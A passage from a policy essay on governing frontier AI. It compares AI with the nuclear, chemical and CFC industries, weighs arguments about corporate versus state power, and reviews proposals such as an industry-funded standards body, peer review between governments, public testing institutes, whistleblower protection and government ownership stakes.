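| State ownership | Complete in 1946, partial after 1954 | States owned most of the weapons, companies most of the plants | Little | Little in the United States |
| Speed of change | Years to build a reactor | Main weapons known for decades | About a decade to replace most CFCs | New models every few months |

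The American government owned the nuclear industry in 1946 because it had paid to create it during the war. Private investors paid for most of frontier AI, so a government that wanted the same control would have to buy or seize it. Plutonium is also scarce and hard to make, while model weights can be copied onto a portable drive. Advanced chips are more like plutonium in this respect, which is one reason plans for verifying limits on AI training begin with counting chips.

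The Price-Anderson Act is a more useful precedent. Frontier developers could ask for a similar limit on their liability in exchange for providing something a government wants. Congress had time to bargain in 1957 because power companies could keep burning coal. A government that fears falling behind a rival in AI may be in more of a hurry and accept worse terms. It could still ask developers for a shared fund like the one reactor owners now support, though far fewer companies would share the cost.

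The chemical industry's cooperation does not show that AI developers would accept similar inspections of frontier models. CMA members did not want to make nerve gas, so the treaty only required them to prove that they weren't making it. A limit on the most capable models would require OpenAI or Anthropic to give up the products their investors are paying for. The comparison works better for a rule requiring developers to protect model weights from theft, which they already want to do.

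Inspectors at a chemical plant also have an easier task than people who test AI models. A laboratory can usually tell whether a sample contains a listed chemical, but a model that fails to break into a computer during a test may still be able to do it with different instructions.

The chlorine that CFCs released into the upper atmosphere was a side effect of their use, so customers lost nothing they valued when it was eliminated. By contrast, Mythos's ability to find software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, and a model without it would be a poor substitute for both. Some other dangers are easier to separate from what customers want. For example, most customers would not miss a model's help with making biological weapons.

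Governments may still learn from DuPont's change of sides where to look for allies. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a coalition of "the green and the greedy", in which environmentalists joined with the companies that expected to gain most from regulation. A developer with good safeguards could gain in the same way if its competitors had to match them. This may be part of why Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which made its rivals publish the kind of safety framework it already had. But DuPont expected the new products to be more profitable than the old ones, and no developer has yet found a safer model that earns more than the most capable one.

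AI also changes much faster. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the chemical weapons treaty took about two decades to negotiate. Anthropic's Mythos 5 came only about two months after Mythos Preview.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for rapid change by banning not only listed chemicals but any toxic chemical produced in quantities that have no legitimate purpose, so a chemist cannot escape the treaty by inventing a new poison. A law on AI could similarly prohibit releasing any model that gives ordinary criminals the ability to shut down a power grid, however little computing its training took. Regulators would need a reliable test for that ability, and they would probably design it with the developer's help.

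## The dispute over corporate power, and proposals to reduce dependence

If a regulator needs a developer's help to write a test for dangerous AI abilities, some people conclude that companies are taking over from governments, while others conclude that governments should have hired more engineers. Political scientists were debating a version of this question years before any head of state worried about frontier models.

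### Are technology companies sovereign?

Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) quotes Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, as arguing that the largest technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over a digital world that regulators cannot reach. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) similarly argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules for AI.

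Bremmer's best-known example, in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), comes from Ukraine. Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites after Russia invaded in 2022. Months later, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend the service to occupied Crimea so that sea drones could attack Russian naval targets there. Musk refused, saying he feared a major escalation, and the Pentagon could not persuade him.

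Musk clearly had power over the operation. But Ukraine had no authority over an American company, and Bremmer describes the Pentagon as pleading with Musk rather than ordering him. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine. The episode shows how much a company can decide while governments rely on its goodwill, but not what would have happened if Washington had insisted.

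Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied to Bremmer in November 2021. In passages reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), Walt argues that companies rely on rules that governments make and enforce, including the limited liability that protects their shareholders. States also control the legitimate use of force, and people turn to them, not to Apple's chief executive, after a terrorist attack or a financial crash. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales.

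The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 closely resembles Walt's Huawei example. Ross Douthat's column that week, The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), warned that Washington would control the on-off switch if American models spread through the world's economies. Huawei's later history is less helpful to Walt, because it suggests that a government can often cut off a company's supplies faster than it can prevent their replacement. By 2023, Huawei was selling phones with advanced chips made in China.

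Bremmer also changed his view, and by 2025 he no longer expected either companies or states to win outright. He described the two as merging, with technology leaders shaping policy from inside the American government and the Communist Party commanding companies in China. In July 2026, he argued in *Why AI needs a global referee* (Bremmer, 2026) that neither the companies nor the US government should oversee AI alone.

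Scholars disagree about which side dominates this merger. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), Atal stresses that founders can capture the state, and notes that technology billionaires gave nearly $400 million to Trump's 2024 campaign. In the same collection, Taggart and Schindler emphasise that rivalry with China has subjected technology companies to the government's demands. Both can be true of a single company, which may need Pentagon contracts while its founder helps to choose the president.

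### Why governments defer without being asked

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how business can influence a government without lobbying it. He observed that companies in a market economy decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to hire. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, so ministers protect business confidence. Political scientists use the term "structural power" for the influence a company has because governments need its investment or products.

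Lindblom also saw that a government can forbid a business activity but can't easily command a company to invest or innovate, so it has to offer inducements, as the Price-Anderson Act did for nuclear power. In AI, a government can order a developer to switch off a model much more easily than it can order the developer to build a better one.

The 2008 banking crisis showed that structural power depends on which side can do without the other. That October, US Treasury secretary Henry Paulson summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept $125 billion of public capital. Some objected, but all nine signed that day. London-based HSBC declined the British government's capital. Culpepper and Reinke (2014) explain in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* that the American banks could not risk antagonising regulators in their main market, whereas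 HSBC did most of its business outside Britain. OpenAI's position is similar to the American banks' when it deals with the US government, and closer to HSBC's when it deals with the Australian government.

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security, Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in limiting it, and vice versa. Companies want to sell powerful models. Most states worry more about regulating too much than too little, because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. Governments have also lost expertise, since about 70 percent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago.

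In *Silicon Sovereigns*, published in January, Chesterman (2026) found "no such appetite for confrontation" with technology companies among governments. Weeks later the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and in June the Commerce Department took two of the company's models offline. Washington's reluctance to confront technology companies therefore depended on what it feared. Chesterman had expected that changing governments' incentives might take a crisis, and the fear of Mythos seems to have had the effect of a small one.

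The companies' reluctance is harder to judge now that their executives ask for regulation. Chesterman suspects that large companies partly want friendly rules that raise their competitors' costs. Arun, in *The Silicon Valley Effect*, goes further and argues that AI companies shape the law and the whole debate about it to protect their business. If that is right, officials may never seriously consider some rules they could enforce. An executive's support for a rule is more convincing if it would have delayed their company's latest model.

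### Can't or won't?

Bremmer's view doesn't by itself show that leaders need executives' consent. Developers operate the controls, but consent matters only if the government can neither make them use those controls nor find someone else to do it. Only Anthropic could switch off Fable for its customers, for example, but it did so within hours of an order.

Walt's view also doesn't account for the fact that a state that could coerce a company may choose not to. People will believe a leader's promise only if they expect the leader to act. Even an enormous fine deters almost nobody if the chance of enforcement is close to zero.

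Putnam's distinction between involuntary and voluntary defection, or between being unable and being unwilling to keep a promise, matters here. A leader is unable if using every lawful power would still not produce the promised result, and unwilling if those powers would work but the leader doesn't use them.

The best evidence of whether the government is unable or unwilling to act is the Commerce Department's serious attempt in June to cut off only foreigners' access. Everyone lost access because Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so the department was unable to do what it intended, at least that evening. Trump's decision not to sign the executive order in May showed unwillingness, since nothing stopped him from signing it.

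Britain's government has chosen not to introduce the AI bill it promised, but its power is also limited, since no British law could override an American ban on sending models abroad for testing. Bremmer (2026) complains in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* that almost nobody is governing AI, which applies at least as well to governments that choose not to act as to those that lack the power to.

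An election can provide another test of whether the government lacks the will or the ability to regulate AI. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, when the leading developers and their models will probably be much the same as in December. If Congress passes a law requiring testing and the president signs it, there was probably no such law before because political will was lacking. If the law passes but officials can't tell which models are dangerous, they lack the ability.

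Lindblom's argument blurs the line between unwillingness and inability, because a government's willingness to act may depend on how severe the consequences would be. A minister who would recall a model only after a disaster is unwilling to accept the consequences of recalling it today. Waiting can also turn unwillingness into inability. Chesterman cites David Collingridge, who observed that a new technology is easy to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, but that control is slow and expensive by the time they know. A government that spends five years building its services on one company's model, and trains no testers of its own, may leave its successor with no good way to act.

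### A standards body that developers pay for

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the process had proved itself, testing would become a condition of selling a model in the United States. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), if the body found major risks, it could also coordinate a slowdown, which competing companies would struggle to arrange among themselves.

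Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of the other two leading developers want different institutions. Amodei would give a federal agency, from its first day, the power to block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Altman prefers an international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

Amodei's proposed agency would immediately end the government's dependence on companies' consent. Hassabis's proposed body would do so only once review became compulsory, and Trump's June executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. If review never became compulsory, companies' participation would remain voluntary, as with earlier pledges, although the testers would be better.

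Brookings would accept the executives' offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. It cites Basel III, international rules on how much capital banks must hold, which national regulators enforce. Brookings also wants standards for how developers treat competitors and customers, such as whether smaller companies can get computing power. Those concerns are reasonable, but adding these standards could delay agreement on tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

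Industry funding is another problem. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the plan to credit ratings before 2008, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. They would have developers pay for shared testing equipment, but would allow no industry money to influence what counts as "safe". Under their proposal, any funding agreement would also guarantee several years of access to a developer's models, including those it uses only internally, so that the developer could not quietly withdraw after a bad result.

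In *The Politics of Inevitability*, Schoemaker (2026) describes Hassabis's plan as a private regulator financed by the developers and answerable to the US government. An American body like this would do little for allies who already depend on Washington. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments, which would give Britain or Japan a voice but not a right to use the models.

### Governments that review one another

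In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, Wagman (2026) prefers the model of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body whose risk group Wagman used to chair. Experts from several countries examine whether a member has suitable laws and whether those laws work, then publish a report. The task force can put a country with serious failings on a "grey list", and banks elsewhere become more cautious about its customers. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.

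Such a system would make it harder for a leader to drop a promise, because the penalty would come from abroad. For example, if Australia promised to make developers report break-ins and then stopped enforcing the rule, foreign experts would say so publicly. The system would not reduce anyone's need for developers' engineers.

Wagman would have reviewers judge results rather than compliance with detailed technical rules, which could be obsolete within months, and notes that the financial system changed behaviour without waiting decades for countries to ratify a treaty. But this approach would probably work badly against the United States. Financial blacklisting hurts because banks in New York and London take it seriously, whereas countries that shunned American AI would lose access to most of the best models. Wagman accepts that an understanding between the United States and China would be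 essential.

### Contracts, testers and whistleblowers

Governments could start with their own purchases. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Chris Percy propose building certification and incident reporting into contracts throughout the supply chain, according to City St George's, a university in London. For example, a public hospital could require its software supplier to report AI failures within three days, and the supplier would then need the same promise from the developer. This needs no treaty and would quickly give governments more information.

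The weakness of this approach is that few contracts are large enough to put pressure on a leading developer. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, which is 0.4 percent of the $50 billion in annual sales used in the earlier examples. Garcez and Percy also want to share accountability among developers, the companies that build on their models, and users. Holding users accountable is fair when they deliberately misuse a model, but only the developer can retrain it.

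Larger public testing institutes would reduce governments' dependence on developers' expertise. Employing two hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year. Any G7 country could afford that, though politicians might object to paying engineers more than ministers earn. Nguyen and colleagues think that people who can test frontier models properly are the scarcest resource, and suggest offering scholarships in return for public service.

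Testing also takes far less computing power than training. Britain's Isambard-AI has under 2 percent of the 320,000 chips in the earlier training example, but enough memory to run a few hundred copies of a model with a trillion parameters. The institute would need the model's weights to run it, and developers are understandably reluctant to hand them over, since a building that held every company's unreleased models would be one of the world's best targets for spies. Without the weights, testers can use public computers to practise on published models and develop new tests, but they still have to ask the developer for access. They also usually depend on the developer to fix any flaws they find.

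Protecting whistleblowers costs much less and lets a government hear from people other than executives. It became an issue in 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

A small increase in the chance of detection could be enough to deter a violation. In the earlier example of a developer that skips a required test, a 50 percent chance was too low, but 56 percent would have been enough. Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine, as American securities law does, would raise the chance further. These payments would work poorly under California's SB 53, because 30 percent of its $1 million maximum penalty is less than many engineers could lose in unvested shares. Employees also cannot report a break-in that nobody at the company has noticed.

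### Buying shares, or the whole company

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The same share of Anthropic would have cost about $97 billion at its June 2026 valuation of $965 billion. That stake would have given the government very little control, because the founders and the company's trust hold most of the votes.

A stake could even make a government's promise less credible. If a recall cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, a government with that stake would lose nearly $10 billion, so officials would have another reason to leave the model on sale. A "golden share", which carries special powers but little financial value, would avoid most of this problem. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters. A golden share in a developer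 could carry a veto over releases, but a licensing law would give the government that power over every developer.

Full public ownership would end the need for a company's consent. Chesterman notes that Britain took over the East India Company's territories and armies in 1858, after a rebellion convinced it that such power should not stay in private hands. Chesterman thinks something similar could happen to AI companies if their systems became so essential that regulation was not enough.

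An American president could not take over an AI developer alone. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could authorize a takeover, but the Constitution would require fair compensation, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for one developer. Rivals might also surpass the developer's model within months, and the engineers needed to improve it could resign.

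### If the state needs nobody's agreement

A government that can act against a company's wishes can do so for bad reasons. It could use its own model to watch its critics, give friendly businesses access to it, or put it into weapons without asking a supplier whether the model is reliable enough. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer fears a combination of state and corporate power with "fewer checks, and even fewer balances".

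Defenders of company independence think governments already intrude too much. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* argues that states are capturing the companies whose technology has become critical, whereas the usual complaint is that companies capture their regulators. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that if Washington politicised its relationship with the developers or overstepped its role, it would slow innovation and make foreigners trust American technology less.

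Defenders of companies' power to refuse governments can point to Apple. In February 2016 a judge ordered the company to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, arguing that the software would endanger all its customers. The government dropped the case in March after an outside firm unlocked the phone, so no court settled whether the government could have forced Apple to do the work. By refusing, Apple made the government argue in public for a power it might otherwise have obtained quietly.

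Supporters of public control answer that companies are an unreliable protection. Edward Snowden's leaks showed that large technology companies had been handing over users' data under secret legal orders. An executive who resists one president may help the next, and voters can't remove Musk or Amodei. Wagman reports that Amodei himself has called AI companies "the next tier of risk". On this view, citizens need statutes, independent courts and a legislature that can question officials. Brookings would add civil society groups, which could object if a government and a developer agreed too readily.

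That answer works only for people the institutions represent. After 1858 a British minister was accountable to Parliament for governing India, but Indians could not vote for that Parliament. Similarly, Canadians would have no more say over a model owned by the US government than they have over one owned by Anthropic.

The proposals also differ in how much of this risk they carry. A public institute can learn what a model does without gaining the right to use it on citizens, whereas a government that owns the developer gets both. Whistleblower laws can restrain both companies and governments if they also protect officials who report that their own agency is misusing AI.
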